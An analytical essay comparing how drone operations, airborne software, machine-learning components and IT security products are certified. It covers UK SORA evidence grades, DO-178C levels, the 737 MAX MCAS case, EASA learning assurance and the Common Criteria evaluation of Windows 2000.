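Under CAA rules, an assessor may not examine a drone that it designed, and neither the firm nor the staff doing the assessment may have helped make, market, maintain or operate it. The staff's pay must not depend on how many assessments they complete or on the results. A firm's approval lasts one year at first. The CAA audits the firm's files at each renewal, visits at intervals, sometimes unannounced, and can suspend or revoke the approval. These measures protect the individual engineer's judgement fairly well, but the firm's income still depends on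 attracting applicants.

A reporting rule probably does more. The assessor must tell the CAA when it takes on an applicant, and if it concludes that the drone falls short, it must send the CAA its reasons. The CAA will therefore know if an applicant who failed with one assessor starts again with another. But an applicant who expects a bad result can withdraw first, and the assessor must then delete the applicant's data within three months. Unless the CAA asks for the data in time, it may learn only that an assessment began and never finished.

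The CAA can also decide without seeing the whole file. The flightworthiness report contains a summary, and the assessor may deliver the detailed assessments after the decision, although the CAA can demand them earlier. Assessors are meant to reduce the workload of a busy authority, but this arrangement means a high evidence grade may depend on one outside firm's reading of data that nobody at the CAA has read.

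### One checked design for many operators

Somebody who buys a drone off the shelf rarely has the design data to prove how it behaves when a part fails. The designer has the data, but under the ordinary procedure each operator applies separately. The CAA addresses this with the SAIL mark, which it describes in a companion document with the same main title, *Unmanned Aircraft System Operations in UK Airspace* (2025). The designer submits the evidence once, an assessor examines it, and the CAA issues a certificate that gives the highest SAIL for which the design qualifies. Operators who fly that design need no further evidence for the requirements the certificate lists.

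The designer doesn't know where those fifty operators will fly, so the designer has to base the evidence on an assumed class of airspace and range of weather. The certificate records the ground risk class, air risk class and containment level, and each operator has to check that the planned flight fits within them. The mark covers only the exact configuration on the certificate. The CAA keeps a database of serial numbers so anyone reviewing an application can confirm a particular drone is covered.

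If fifty operators rely on the same SAIL mark, a fault missed in that one assessment goes into all fifty fleets. If each operator had the drone assessed separately, one of the assessors might notice the fault. The CAA can respond by revoking the certificate for every drone already sold under it, for example after a bad software update.

At SAIL I and II, the mark involves less checking than its name suggests. The CAA's guidance has assessors routinely verify collision avoidance and safety objectives 5, 8 and 13, where they apply. Objective 5 does not apply below SAIL III, and the other two are missing from the CAA's list of requirements for designers. Read literally, this leaves only collision avoidance, and only for drones meant to fly beyond the pilot's sight where they could meet other aircraft. For everything else the designer uploads evidence that the assessor is free to leave unexamined.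 That includes containment, even though SAIL I and II are the levels at which the CAA's containment requirements are strictest. (A separate rule in the same document tells assessors to verify everything on the agreed list, so practice may be stricter than the guidance.)

### After the approval

An evidence grade applies to the drone as it was tested, but drones may be modified later. The CAA treats modifications differently depending on who makes them. If an operator applying for an authorisation wants to modify a marked drone, the assessor decides whether the change is major, and a major change voids the mark for that drone. If the designer changes the design, the designer decides whether the change is major, using the CAA's definitions. The designer must apply for a new certificate after a major change. After a minor one, the designer can keep the old certificate and "should" notify the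 CAA, which uses that word for a strong recommendation, not a duty.

The designer therefore judges whether the old evidence still applies, despite having the most to gain from keeping the certificate. A designer who switches to a cheaper parachute fabric might sincerely regard the change as minor, and the mark would then still rest on drop tests of the old fabric.

The CAA checks manufacturing more closely. From SAIL III upwards, any change to the manufacturing process requires a new certificate. At SAIL V and VI, where the CAA demands high assurance that the manufacturer is competent, it also requires recurring audits to confirm that the drones still match the design when they leave the factory. It requires no such audits at lower levels, and a SAIL mark otherwise lasts for as long as the drone stays in service. The assessor's own approval expires after a year. This difference is a little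 odd, since a design is just as likely to drift from what was approved.

### Europe and the United States

EASA lightly edited version 2.5 to fit EU law before adopting it in Decision 2025/018/R. The main difference from Britain is that EASA itself examines the design for the riskiest operations, while the CAA can rely on an assessor's advice. The European system requires type certification, the full design approval that airliners also need, at SAIL V and VI. EASA also issues design verification reports, which record its own check of a drone. When the CAA compared the two systems in 2024, it said it would do neither.

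British assessors' approvals are not valid abroad, and in 2024 the CAA said that no mutual recognition of SORA approvals existed anywhere. A manufacturer who sells in Britain and abroad may have to pay for two examinations of the same drone.

In August 2025, the US Federal Aviation Administration proposed rules, called Part 108, for drone flights beyond the pilot's sight. Manufacturers would declare that their drones meet industry standards that the agency has accepted. Operators would need a permit for lower-risk flights and a certificate for higher-risk ones. Unlike SORA, the proposal does not include separate integrity and assurance grades for each measure.

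### What the checking costs

sUAS News lists the CAA's fees for a first application in 2026/27, along with an hourly rate of £346 for assessments that overrun. Dividing one by the other gives the last column:

| SAIL | Fee | Hours at £346 |
|---|---|---|
| I | £2,422 | 7 |
| II | £3,806 | 11 |
| III | £10,380 | 30 |
| IV | £13,840 | 40 |
| V or VI | £17,300 | 50 |

Every fee corresponds to a whole number of hours, so the CAA seems to have set the fees by estimating how long its staff need. The biggest increase comes at SAIL III, where the CAA planned to start checking every objective. Under the old system, an operator paid £2,185 for a standard first application in 2024/25, whatever the risk, and £625 for a renewal.

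The fees give operators another reason to buy better evidence. In the earlier example, the operation was rated SAIL III when a third party verified the parachute and SAIL IV when the applicant relied on its own test data. At these fees, verification saves the operator £3,460, which may or may not cover the assessor's bill.

The pseudonymous writer of the sUAS News article has a broader complaint than price. A good operating safety case, the article argues, presented the aircraft, the crew, the procedures and the risk controls as one coherent argument. UK SORA breaks that argument into dozens of separate claims, each with its own file, and operators end up maintaining paperwork when they could be flying, testing and training. Small firms can't manage it without consultants. The article concedes that the old system could be inconsistent and depended heavily on how well the applicant wrote.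 (It also counts 24 safety objectives, where UK SORA has 17.)

Some of this fragmentation is unavoidable if each measure gets its own grades, because the authority has to know which evidence supports which claim. The complaint is stronger where measures interact. For example, an applicant who completes one file on parachutes and another on shelter could easily never ask whether a drone that has lost its parachute can also break through the roofs below, because that question is about the whole operation.

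The article also objects to the population figures that set the starting risk class. A beach can go from empty to crowded in a few hours, while the census takes place every ten years. The CAA accepts other sources, including applicants' own surveys, and reviews how applicants reached their figures. But integrity and assurance grades apply only to measures and objectives, so a population estimate gets no evidence grade of its own, even though an error in it can change the SAIL as much as a failed parachute test can.

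The CAA gave its main defence of asking for all this evidence in its 2024 proposal, before the dispute over fees. It called the additional effort "minimal" because applicants had to gather the evidence anyway and only needed to upload it. That is a fair answer about uploading, but the fees mostly pay for people to read the evidence. Decision 60 does more to address the complaint. The CAA said the decision would reduce avoidable findings and support proportionate assessments, Unmanned Airspace reported. The decision also relaxed containment requirements and recognised industry standards for parachutes. A standard can settle in advance how many test drops are enough, which JARUS's main text leaves open.

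### Whether better evidence makes flights safer

sUAS News argues that the safety record doesn't justify the burden. It cites the CAA's count of 55 drone accidents and serious incidents in 2024, in a sector with about 220,000 active registered flyers and operators and more than 2,500 authorisations for medium-risk flights. It adds that there is no clear evidence of a commercial multirotor drone killing anyone while operating under the CAA's rules.

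A record without deaths is weaker evidence than it seems. To show with 95% confidence that the death rate is below JARUS's target of one per million flight hours, operators would need about three million hours without a death, or 1,200 hours for each of the 2,500 authorisations. The article doesn't give the total hours flown, so its figures can't show whether drones were already meeting the target before UK SORA.

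These figures also don't show whether flights with higher evidence grades are safer. They are totals for 2024, before UK SORA took effect, with no breakdown by SAIL or assurance level. Even a simple breakdown by SAIL could mislead, because the CAA demands the strongest evidence from the riskiest operations. Those operations might have more accidents per hour than the rest even if the evidence made each of them safer.

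Low containment would allow a fairer comparison, because the CAA has changed the evidence it asks for but not the purpose of the requirement. If low-containment drones escape their permitted areas more often per flight hour now that a declaration is enough, the earlier checks were probably preventing some escapes. If the rate stays the same over enough hours, operators will have a good case that uploading the evidence did little to prevent escapes. The CAA would need records of flight hours and escapes by containment level from before and after the change.

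## Aircraft certification, where severity sets the evidence required

Drone authorities grade integrity and assurance separately, whereas in airliner certification the severity of a possible failure determines how carefully engineers must build and check a function. The grade people in the industry usually quote, the development assurance level, describes only how carefully that work is done.

### From a failure to a list of objectives

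The process starts with a functional hazard assessment. Engineers go through everything the aircraft does and ask what would happen if each function stopped, worked at the wrong moment or gave a wrong output. They put each failure into one of five categories. A catastrophic failure can kill many people and destroy the aircraft. A hazardous one might kill or seriously injure a few people, or overload the crew so badly that they can't be relied on to fly accurately. A major failure reduces safety margins and adds noticeably to the crew's work, and a minor one does both slightly. Failures in the fifth category have no effect on safety.

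Each category has a tolerable probability per flight hour and a level from A to E. According to LDRA's *DO-178C Technical Briefing*, engineers set the level under ARP4754B, an industry guideline for developing aircraft systems, and pass it down to the hardware and software that perform the function. For software, the level determines which objectives developers must meet under DO-178C, the main industry standard for airborne software. The counts below are from Rapita Systems, which sells tools for testing such software, and the rate for level D is from Lohn (2020), *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*.

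| Level | Worst failure | Tolerable rate per flight hour | Objectives | Of these, with independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous | 1 in 10,000,000 | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major | 1 in 100,000 | 62 | 8 |
| D | Minor | about 1 in 1,000 | 26 | 5 |
| E | No safety effect | none | 0 | 0 |

Other published tables list 30, 18, 5 and 2 objectives with independence. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* tells applicants to satisfy all the objectives for their level, so thorough testing can't make up for a missing review.

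Between levels C and A, the number of objectives rises by only nine, while the number that must be met with independence roughly quadruples. The highest levels therefore differ from level C largely in who does the checking. According to Ansys' *What is DO-178C*, an objective is met with independence when the person who verifies an item did not produce it. The verifier can work for the same company, which benefits from a favourable result whoever does the checking, so independence guards against an engineer's blind spots better than against the company's interests.

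The tests also get stricter from level C to level A. Suppose software extends the panels that slow an aircraft after landing if the wheels are on the ground and the engines are idling, or if the pilot pulls a lever. Each of these three conditions can be true or false, which makes eight combinations. At level C, testers have to run every statement in the program, and one test in which the panels extend may be enough for this part. At level B, they also need a test in which the panels stay in. At level A, they have to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself, which takes at least four of the eight combinations. A program with "or" mistyped for "and" could easily pass the level C test but would fail at level A.

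### Careful work and redundant design

The rate of less than one failure in a billion hours applies to the aircraft's function, so a level A label doesn't show that the software fails that rarely. The level describes the work that goes into the software. *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* says the level is proportional to the quality assurance required in production. Lohn quotes a warning in DO-178C that the likelihood of a software error "cannot be quantified in the same way as for random hardware failures".

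Testing can't practically show that a catastrophic failure happens less than once in a billion hours. To show this with 95% confidence, testers would need about three billion hours without such a failure, or some 340,000 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft. Certifiers rely instead on the belief that careful work leaves few enough errors. The airlines' safety record gives that belief a good deal of support, though it doesn't show which of the 71 objectives contributed to that record.

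The protection comes from the design of the whole system. If two flight computers each break down once in 100,000 hours and either can take over from the other, the chance that both break down in the same hour is one in ten billion, as long as the breakdowns are independent. If both computers run the same program, a programming error can stop them together, however reliable the hardware is. Two programs written by separate teams may fail at different times, but the teams can still make the same mistake, particularly if they share a faulty requirement.

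Redundancy can also reduce the evidence needed for each part. Lohn writes that carmakers may split a function that needs their highest level, D, between two independent components built to level B. Aircraft designers have a similar option. A component's level is therefore a poor guide to how safe the aircraft is, since a level B component with a sound backup may protect passengers better than a level A component without one.

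### One label for a failure rate and a set of methods

The safety integrity levels of IEC 61508, or SILs, run from 1 to 4, each with a target failure rate. Lohn gives these approximate limits, per hour for systems that work continuously and per use for systems that act only now and then:

| Level | Failures per hour | Failures per use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 |
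| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

The same label also determines how engineers should work. The standard contains tables of techniques for specifying, writing and testing software, with stronger recommendations at higher levels. An independent person can be enough to assess the result at SIL 1, but at SIL 4 the assessor has to come from an independent organisation, which is a stricter definition of independence than DO-178C's.

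When a supplier calls a valve controller "SIL 3", a buyer could take that to mean that it fails less than once in 1,000 uses, or that its makers used the recommended methods. The second claim supports the first only if the methods reliably produce that failure rate. The experts who wrote the tables had to judge whether they do, because hardly anyone can have many teams build the same system with different methods and count the failures.

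For systems that act rarely, a buyer can sometimes check the failure rate directly. About 3,000 realistic trials without a failure would support the SIL 3 figure with 95% confidence. For a system that works continuously, the same check would take about 30 million hours of operation without a failure, so the buyer has to trust the methods instead. Merging the claim about the rate with the claim about the methods does the most harm where the rate is hardest to test. This merging is also one reason some researchers want to replace integrity levels with explicit arguments when assessing AI systems.

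### MCAS, a major failure that was catastrophic

Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, to the 737 MAX because the aircraft's larger engines, mounted further forward, changed how it handled when the nose was high. MCAS tilted the horizontal tail to bring the nose down. On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, false readings from one sensor repeatedly activated it. Both aircraft crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

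In a September 2019 safety recommendation report, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that Boeing had rated unintended MCAS activation as major in normal flight. Boeing based this rating on the assumption that pilots would recognise the problem, pull back on the controls, trim the tail back, and if necessary follow a memorised procedure that cuts power to the tail's trim motor. To test this, Boeing had pilots fly a simulator in which the tail moved as MCAS would move it. The simulation left out the sensor fault, so the pilots did not face the shaking control column or the airspeed and altitude warnings that a real crew would face at the same time.

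At first MCAS could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees per activation, and only if the aircraft was at a steep angle and pulling a high g-force. In 2016 Boeing extended the function to low speeds, raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and dropped the g-force condition. It reassessed the failure and still rated it as major. Indonesia's accident investigators, the KNKT, reported in 2019 that the tail never reached the new limit in Boeing's simulator tests for the hazard assessment. Boeing had also reasoned that repeated activations would be no worse than one, because the pilots would correct each one. It did not record the updated analysis in its safety assessment of the tail's control system, where specialists at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) would have looked for it.

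The rating determined what evidence Boeing needed. According to the KNKT, Boeing had to carry out two detailed studies for hazardous and catastrophic failures, but not for major ones. One study works through the ways each part can fail, and the other traces a dangerous event back to its possible causes. A major failure may also happen as often as once in 100,000 hours, which a single sensor can plausibly achieve. A catastrophic rating would have cut the tolerable rate by a factor of 10,000, and designers may not let any single failure cause a catastrophe, so Boeing would have had to use a second sensor or give MCAS less power.

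Boeing employees whom the FAA had authorised to act on its behalf did much of the checking. An international panel of aviation authorities, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, concluded in October 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's proposed certification work was adequate. The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that key FAA certification engineers had not known about the increase in MCAS's power. According to the House transportation committee's final report of September 2020, a Boeing test pilot in 2012 took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the FAA about this.

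The MCAS software did what Boeing's requirements specified, and most DO-178C objectives concern whether software meets its requirements. Level A testing would therefore have confirmed that MCAS pushed the nose down whenever its one sensor reported a steep angle. It would have been far more useful to trace an unwanted activation back to that sensor and to run the simulator with the alarms on.

Because MCAS was mistakenly given a low severity rating early on, it received less of the analysis that might have exposed the mistake, and the FAA had less reason to look closely. Boeing also had an interest in the outcome. The House committee found that Boeing staff had worried that presenting MCAS as a new function would mean more certification work and more pilot training.

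The development assurance level grades the work that follows the severity judgement, but the scheme does not grade the judgement itself. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation "major" based on an assumption about human reactions that its own test pilot had contradicted, yet the rating had the same effect as one backed by a hundred simulator trials. An authority could reduce this weakness by asking for evidence for the severity rating before accepting it, and by asking what the rating would be if its main assumption were false. An unwanted MCAS activation is catastrophic if the pilots don't respond in time, so a certifier would want very good evidence that they will.

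Carmakers state explicitly how well they assume a driver can control a failure. Under ISO 26262, the standard for vehicle electronics, engineers rate how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises, and how easily a driver could control it. In the table Lohn reproduces, which combines the three ratings, a function that could cause the severest harm in the most common situations needs level D if the driver can hardly control the failure, but only level B if control is simple. Engineers can still misjudge the driver, but a reviewer can see which rating to challenge.

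Before the FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, Boeing improved the protection by changing MCAS to compare two sensors, activate only once per event, and never overpower a pilot pulling back on the controls. The NTSB had also recommended that the FAA have Boeing revisit its other safety assessments for the MAX that assumed pilots would respond immediately, and account for all the alerts a crew might face at once.

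### What replaces reading the code

DO-178C assumes that people designed the software and that other people can follow the design. A reviewer can pick a line of code and ask which requirement it serves. In a trained neural network, the ordinary program is often short and mostly multiplies and adds, while the behaviour comes from thousands or millions of numbers set during training. *SAE International and EUROCAE's ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by two standards bodies to the FAA, identifies this as the gap in current certification, because nobody can trace the machine-developed low-level design back to the function's purpose.

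The test rules also don't work for neural networks, because a single image can run every line of a network's program. A tester could report complete coverage after one test and still know almost nothing about how the network will handle the next image.

EASA's answer is "learning assurance", set out in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning (2024). EASA defines this as the planned and systematic actions that show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The trained component must meet its requirements at a specified level of performance, work on data it wasn't trained on, and stay reliable when conditions vary. Learning assurance shifts most of the scrutiny from the code to the data and the training.

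One of EASA's worked cases is a camera system, developed with the company Daedalean, that guides an aircraft to a runway. Developers of such a system first have to define the conditions in which it will operate, such as the types of runway, weather and light. They then have to show that the data covers those conditions and that the labels are correct. A high average score can hide failures in rare conditions. If snow-covered runways make up 0.2% of the test images and the network misses half of them, it can still score 99.9% overall.

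The developers also need separate data for training and testing, since a network can score well on images it has already learned from. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article in the aviation training press, quotes EASA as requiring independent data sets, records of where the data came from, and monitoring once the system is in service. After training, the developers have to verify the network again in the form that will run on the aircraft, because converting it for smaller hardware can change its outputs. EASA calls the whole sequence a W-shaped process, in which the first V covers training the model and the second covers putting it into the aircraft.

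So a reviewer can ask who labelled the images, why so few of them show runways at dusk, and what the network does when the lens is dirty, but can no longer ask why a line of code is there. The answers are useful, but they support only a statistical claim about the network's behaviour, whereas a reviewer of ordinary code could sometimes establish what a program would do in every case.

Lohn shows how hard it can be to support a statistical claim about failure rates. If a classifier processes ten images a second and every error counts as a failure, it needs an accuracy of 99.999997% to meet the level D rate of one failure in a thousand hours. The best image classifiers in 2020 were wrong more than once in a hundred images on a standard benchmark. To demonstrate the level D rate with 95% confidence, testers would need about 108 million independent images without an error, and level C would take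 a hundred times as many. These figures overstate the problem for a real camera system, which sees the same runway in hundreds of successive frames and can ignore one bad reading. But the same fog can affect successive frames, so errors tend to occur together, and testers can't count the frames as independent trials in the system's favour.

Another problem, even with a huge test set, is that developers usually draw test images at random from the same collection as the training images, while an aircraft will sooner or later encounter something the collection lacks. Lohn's experiments suggest that performance declines gradually as inputs become less familiar. This is better than a sudden collapse, but it also means there may be no clear sign that a system has left the conditions its developers tested.

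EASA accepts that developers may be unable to meet all its objectives on learning assurance and on explaining the network's results, so it lets them add "safety risk mitigation", such as a monitor that watches the network's output and hands over to a conventional backup system. They can't use this to excuse gaps in the safety assessment, and they may have to show that the backup is independent of the network. In effect, an applicant can make up for weak evidence about one part by adding protection elsewhere. That seems sound if the added system is simple enough to check by conventional methods and can detect when the network is wrong. The second condition may be the harder one to meet when the network has identified the wrong runway in a camera image.

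Outside researchers have doubts about the objectives. *Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation* (2025) reports criticism that developers can verify some of them only by experiment and others not at all. The methods are most convincing where engineers can check the network's answers against an original, as they can with compression but not with runway recognition. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) applies EASA's approach to a collision-avoidance system that uses neural networks for compression, and describes the operating conditions in more detail than earlier work on the same problem.

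### Rules that are still drafts

Because the methods are unproven, EASA has limited how much can depend on them. Under Issue 02, it will initially accept no trained components at levels A or B, and those trained on unlabelled data may go no higher than level D. It also rules out the usual reduction in level for redundant designs, so an applicant can't get around the limit by splitting a critical function between two networks. The SAE and EUROCAE draft likewise stops at level C. It covers only models that are trained on labelled examples before they enter service and stay fixed afterwards.

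None of this was settled by late 2026:

| Document | Status |
|---|---|
| EASA's concept paper, Issue 02 | Published March 2024, as guidance |
| EASA's proposed rules, NPA 2025-07 | Published 10 November 2025 |
| EASA's concept paper, proposed Issue 03 | Published 3 June 2026, open for comment until 12 August |
| SAE and EUROCAE's ARP6983 / ED-324 | Draft, due 31 December 2026 |

The dates for EASA's documents come from a paper EASA (2026) presented to a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. NPA 2025-07 would turn the ideas behind learning assurance into detailed specifications, partly to meet the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. It is only a general framework, and Unmanned Airspace reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply it to the rules for each area of aviation. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that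 EASA was still moving towards those specific requirements in September 2026. The proposed Issue 03, released for comment, adds systems that learn by trial and error and systems that operate with no person present.

The joint standard has been delayed. SAE International and EUROCAE began work on it in 2019, and SAE's first ballot, which closed in April 2025, drew about 1,800 comments. At that point they aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the responsible working group's page, now lists publication for the end of December, with the supporting information and use cases due in mid-2027.

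The cap at level C still depends on somebody rating the severity correctly. If a developer rates a wrong runway suggestion as major because it assumes the pilot will notice and correct it, the network qualifies for level C on the same kind of assumption that Boeing made about MCAS. Keeping people in charge doesn't remove this problem. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that humans must remain the sole decision-makers, but the more a safety case depends on pilots catching errors, the more evidence it needs that they do. EASA warns in its conference paper that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal conditions as well as normal ones.

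The same paper gives a rule for AI tools that engineers use on the ground, such as one that drafts test cases. If somebody fully and independently verifies everything the tool produces, the tool may need no approval of its own. If engineers rely on its output without that check, they have to show that the tool is good enough for the risk involved. This second requirement also applies when an engineer checks every test case at first but later only glances at them, though the engineer probably won't have told the certifier about the change.

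## Security certification, where functions and assurance were split

Aircraft certifiers can base the required evidence on how severe a failure would be, because the designers know what each function is for. The maker of an operating system can't know whether a buyer will use it to store household files or military plans. Security evaluators therefore grade the product and leave buyers to decide whether it is good enough for their purpose. Since the 1980s, governments have changed their minds more than once about whether to grade a product's security functions and the assurance behind them together or separately.

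### One class for features and testing

The US Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), known as the Orange Book and first published in 1983, graded security features and assurance on a single scale. It sorted computer systems into seven classes: D, C1, C2, B1, B2, B3 and A1. Every class above D required security features, testing and documentation. At C2, a system had to identify each user, log actions that affected security, and stop users from reading data that others had left in memory. Testers had to search it for obvious flaws. At B1, the system also had to attach sensitivity labels to files and deny access to anyone without the matching clearance. A team of specialists had to analyse its design and code thoroughly, and the developer had to remove or neutralise every flaw they found.

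This suited a department mainly worried about classified documents. A bank might have wanted the features of C2 with the code analysis of B1, but no class offered that combination. A system with the features of B1 and the testing of C2 could get no higher than C2, much like under the minimum rule for drones. The rating didn't show whether the system's features or its testing had limited it.

### The European split

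France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom separated functions from assurance in their *Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria* (1991), or ITSEC. A maker could specify any security functions, or pick one of ten ready-made sets, and then ask for an evaluation at a level from E1 to E6. Level E0 stood for inadequate confidence. The four governments also showed how their scheme corresponded to the American one:

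| Orange Book class | ITSEC functions | ITSEC level |
|---|---|---|
| D | none specified | E0 |
| C1 | F-C1 | E1 |
| C2 | F-C2 | E2 |
| B1 | F-B1 | E3 |
| B2 | F-B2 | E4 |
| B3 | F-B3 | E5 |
| A1 | F-B3 | E6 |

The last two rows have the same functions, so an A1 system differed from a B3 system only in that its makers had shown more about it. Under ITSEC the bank could ask for F-C2 at E3, a pairing that isn't in the table.

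ITSEC's levels graded correctness, or whether the developer implemented the functions properly. A developer can implement a four-digit PIN check correctly, and an attacker with unlimited tries will still get past it in at most 10,000 guesses. ITSEC therefore had evaluators judge effectiveness separately, including whether the functions suited the threats and worked well together. They also rated the mechanisms' strength against direct attack as basic, medium or high.

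An ITSEC result had three parts. The functions and the strength rating together came close to a protection grade, and the E level was an evidence grade. The separation was imperfect because ITSEC defined strength as "confidence" that a mechanism would withstand attack, which sounds like evidence. A product could also be rated E0 either because it had a flaw or because its maker had failed to supply a document. The drafters doubted that anyone would want high confidence in a product's correctness while requiring only weak mechanisms.

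### The Common Criteria

In 1993, US officials announced that they would work with the Canadians and Europeans on a single scheme, according to the *Information Technology Security Workshop Proceedings*. The result was the Common Criteria, now an international standard, and more than thirty countries recognise its certificates.

The standard contains a catalogue of functional requirements, which describe what a product does, such as recording failed logins. A separate catalogue of assurance requirements describes what the developer and the evaluator must do to support the claims, such as testing each interface. A protection profile is a standard selection from these catalogues for one type of product, along with the assumed threats and conditions. The maker of a product writes a security target, which states the claims made for the product, the parts of it that the evaluation covers, and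 the assumptions that apply. An accredited laboratory evaluates the product against its security target, and a national authority reviews the laboratory's work.

The seven evaluation assurance levels are ready-made packages of assurance requirements. In version 2.1 of the standard, from 1999, three of them worked roughly like this:

| | Level 2 | Level 4 | Level 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Name** | Structurally tested | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | Formally verified design and tested |
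| **What the evaluator examines** | A description of the interfaces and the overall design | The detailed design and a sample of the source code as well | All the source code, and proofs that the design meets the specification |
| **How the evaluator tests** | Repeats a sample of the developer's tests and adds some | The same, but the developer's tests must cover every security interface | Repeats all the developer's tests and adds some |
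| **Attacks the evaluator looks for** | Obvious ones | Those open to an attacker with low skill and resources | Those open to an attacker with high skill and resources |

Even at the top, the mathematics mostly concerns the design. The standard doesn't require anyone to prove that the finished program matches it.

The last row suggests that a level grades protection as well as evidence. An evaluator who uses stronger attacks provides more evidence, and a product that survives them has also shown more protection. This holds only within the security target. If the target assumes that nobody hostile can reach the network, the evaluator has no reason to attack from there at any level.

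### Windows 2000 at level 4

In October 2002, Microsoft obtained a level 4 certificate for Windows 2000 with Service Pack 3 and one further patch. Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC), a commercial laboratory, evaluated the system. Under the American scheme, developers hire and pay the laboratory. Microsoft executive Craig Mundie put the cost of certification at "many millions" of dollars, Information Security News reported.

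Microsoft claimed conformance to the Controlled Access Protection Profile. The profile takes its name, and broadly its functions, from the Orange Book's class C2, "Controlled Access Protection". Under it, users log in, owners decide who can open their files, and the system keeps a record. People who compare the schemes usually match level 4 to ITSEC's E3, which ITSEC had paired with B1. Because the standard grades functions and assurance separately, Microsoft could support a C2-style claim with roughly B1-style evidence.

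The profile was meant for a "non-hostile and well-managed user community" and for "inadvertent or casual attempts" to breach security. It explicitly excluded determined attacks by hostile and well-funded people. The National Information Assurance Partnership, which runs the American scheme, lists further assumptions in its *Validation Report Microsoft Corporation Windows 2000* (2002): administrators are competent and honest, outsiders can't physically reach the machines, and every part of the network is under one management with the same security rules. The report also assumes that users may try to exceed their permissions, but that all of them are cleared for the level of sensitive information the system holds.

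Connecting an office computer to the internet breaks the certificate's assumption about the network, so the certificate doesn't apply to that computer. This doesn't by itself mean the computer is unsafe.

Within those limits, SAIC tested extensively. It installed Windows in five configurations, from a stand-alone workstation to the server that manages a network's logins, and ran Microsoft's whole automated test suite on each, although level 4 required only a sample. It also ran each manual test on one configuration and wrote new tests for areas it thought Microsoft had missed or covered badly.

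Two decisions during the evaluation made conformance easier. The profile required two methods of selecting events from the security log, and Windows had only one. The American authority ruled that the profile was meant to require either method, because its format had no way to write "or". The profile also required a check that the underlying hardware was working properly. Microsoft and SAIC argued that this didn't apply because the hardware was part of the product under evaluation, and the authority agreed "after considerable discussion". Both rulings may well be right, but it is a little uncomfortable that SAIC, the laboratory, argued its client's side on which requirements the client had to meet. The certificate records conformance without mentioning the rulings, so a buyer would find them only in the report's appendix.

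### What Shapiro got right and wrong

Jonathan Shapiro, a security researcher at Johns Hopkins University, wrote the best-known criticism of the certificate, *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*. He argued that a buyer learns nothing useful from a level without knowing the requirements behind it. For example, a program that paints the screen red with great reliability could correctly be certified at level 4, even though it would be useless to a buyer who needs the screen painted black.

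Based on the profile's assumptions, he advised buyers not to connect the computer to the internet, run e-mail on it, or install software from anyone they couldn't trust completely. This advice is blunt but fair. The warning about the internet follows almost directly from the assumption of a single management.

His account of the level itself is less reliable. He wrote that level 4 amounts to a review of paperwork and that evaluators aren't required to examine the software. But the certificate's page in a public database, sec-certs' *Microsoft Windows 2000 Professional, Server, and Advanced Server with SP3 and Q326886*, lists requirement ADV_IMP.1, under which evaluators examine part of the source code. It also lists an independent search for vulnerabilities. Microsoft (2002) exaggerated in the other direction when it said that SAIC conducts "exhaustive testing at the source-code level", since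 ADV_IMP.1 covers only a sample of the code.

Shapiro also joked that the government had now rigorously confirmed that Windows security was hopelessly inadequate. That doesn't follow. A product that meets a modest standard might meet a tougher one or might not, and nobody had evaluated Windows against a tougher one. Shapiro acknowledged that the profile was the most complete one then standardised for operating systems, and that commercial systems such as Linux were no better in this respect. (He was also building a rival operating system, which he expected to reach level 7.)

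His strongest point is that people misread the number. Microsoft called the certificate a milestone for its security programme and publicised it heavily. On a cryptography mailing list that November, Adam Shostack remarked that people considered level 4 systems good enough for serious deployment. Shapiro (2002), in *Windows 2000 declared secure*, agreed that businesses thought so but said they were wrong, because attackers routinely broke into such systems. He partly blamed the standard's own community, which had allowed some "grade inflation" so that vendors wouldn't see assurance as impossibly hard. The profile, for example, described its environment as one of "moderate" risk. Jarvis (2004), in *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, criticised the people who kept citing Shapiro's article, but he too complained that readers often overstate what a level shows about security.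 These are experts' impressions, and a survey of buyers would be better evidence. Still, readers could easily mistake "4 out of 7" for a security score when the assumptions were in a separate document.

Windows Vista shows the problem with reading the level as a security score. An Australian authority certified Vista and Windows Server 2008 at level 1 while the American evaluation at level 4 was still under way, as Microsoft told customers. The level 4 certificate followed in September 2009. The main change was in how much the evaluators had checked, but a buyer who read the level as a score would have thought Windows had become three levels more secure.

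### Fixed tests in place of levels

The American scheme has since dropped the levels. Patel (2026), a former evaluator, describes the replacement in *SoK*, a review of what goes wrong in Common Criteria evaluations. A product now has to match the protection profile for its category exactly, and the laboratory has to run the test activities prescribed for each requirement. The 2022 revision of the standard includes this model.

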